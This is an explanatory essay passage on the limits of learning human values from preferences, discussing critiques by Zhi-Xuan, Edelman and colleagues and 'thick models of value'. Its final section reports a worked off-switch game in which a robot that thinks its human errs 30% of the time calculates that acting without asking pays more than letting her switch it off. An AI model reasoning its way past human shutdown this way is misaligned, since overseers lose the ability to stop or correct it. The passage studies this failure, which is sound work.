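Critics make a similar complaint about AI systems that learn what people value by fitting a utility function to their choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject three assumptions behind this approach: that preferences adequately represent values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that matching AI to preference data makes it safe.

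*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examines 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a substitute. The sample may exaggerate how common this is, because it includes only papers that cite at least one of four well-known works, most of which are about learning from human feedback.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a list of preferences records what people choose but not why. Someone may put her career before her relationships because she is ambitious or because others expect it of her, and her choices look the same either way. A recommendation system can mistake compulsive scrolling for a wish to connect with friends. Two groups that disagree about free speech may have reasons they could debate, but their preferences show only that they rank free speech and content moderation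 differently. If we look only at preferences, a society's rejection of slavery also looks like an arbitrary change of taste.

Economists have tried to infer people's values from their choices by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that preference data can't be used to determine which conditions to exclude. Their objection is strongest against inferring values from choices alone. A utility function could rank friendship above scrolling, but its designer would need evidence beyond the person's choices that they value friendship more.

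Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent people's reasons and distinguish lasting values from impulses. If someone asked for help with her health, for example, an assistant might learn that she wanted vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical. Even an assistant that understood why its user valued both honesty and kindness would still have to decide what to do when the two conflicted.

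Mistakes about human preferences can also affect whether an AI system accepts correction. Benavoli and colleagues build on a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues devised, in which a robot can act immediately or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. If she always judges correctly, letting her decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot defers to her. But if it believes that she judges wrongly 30% of the time, letting her decide is worth only

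0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 5,

so it acts without asking.

A robot that learns a person's preferences from forced choices could come to believe that she often makes mistakes, because it would count her arbitrary picks between options she can't compare as errors. It would then have less reason to let her switch it off.
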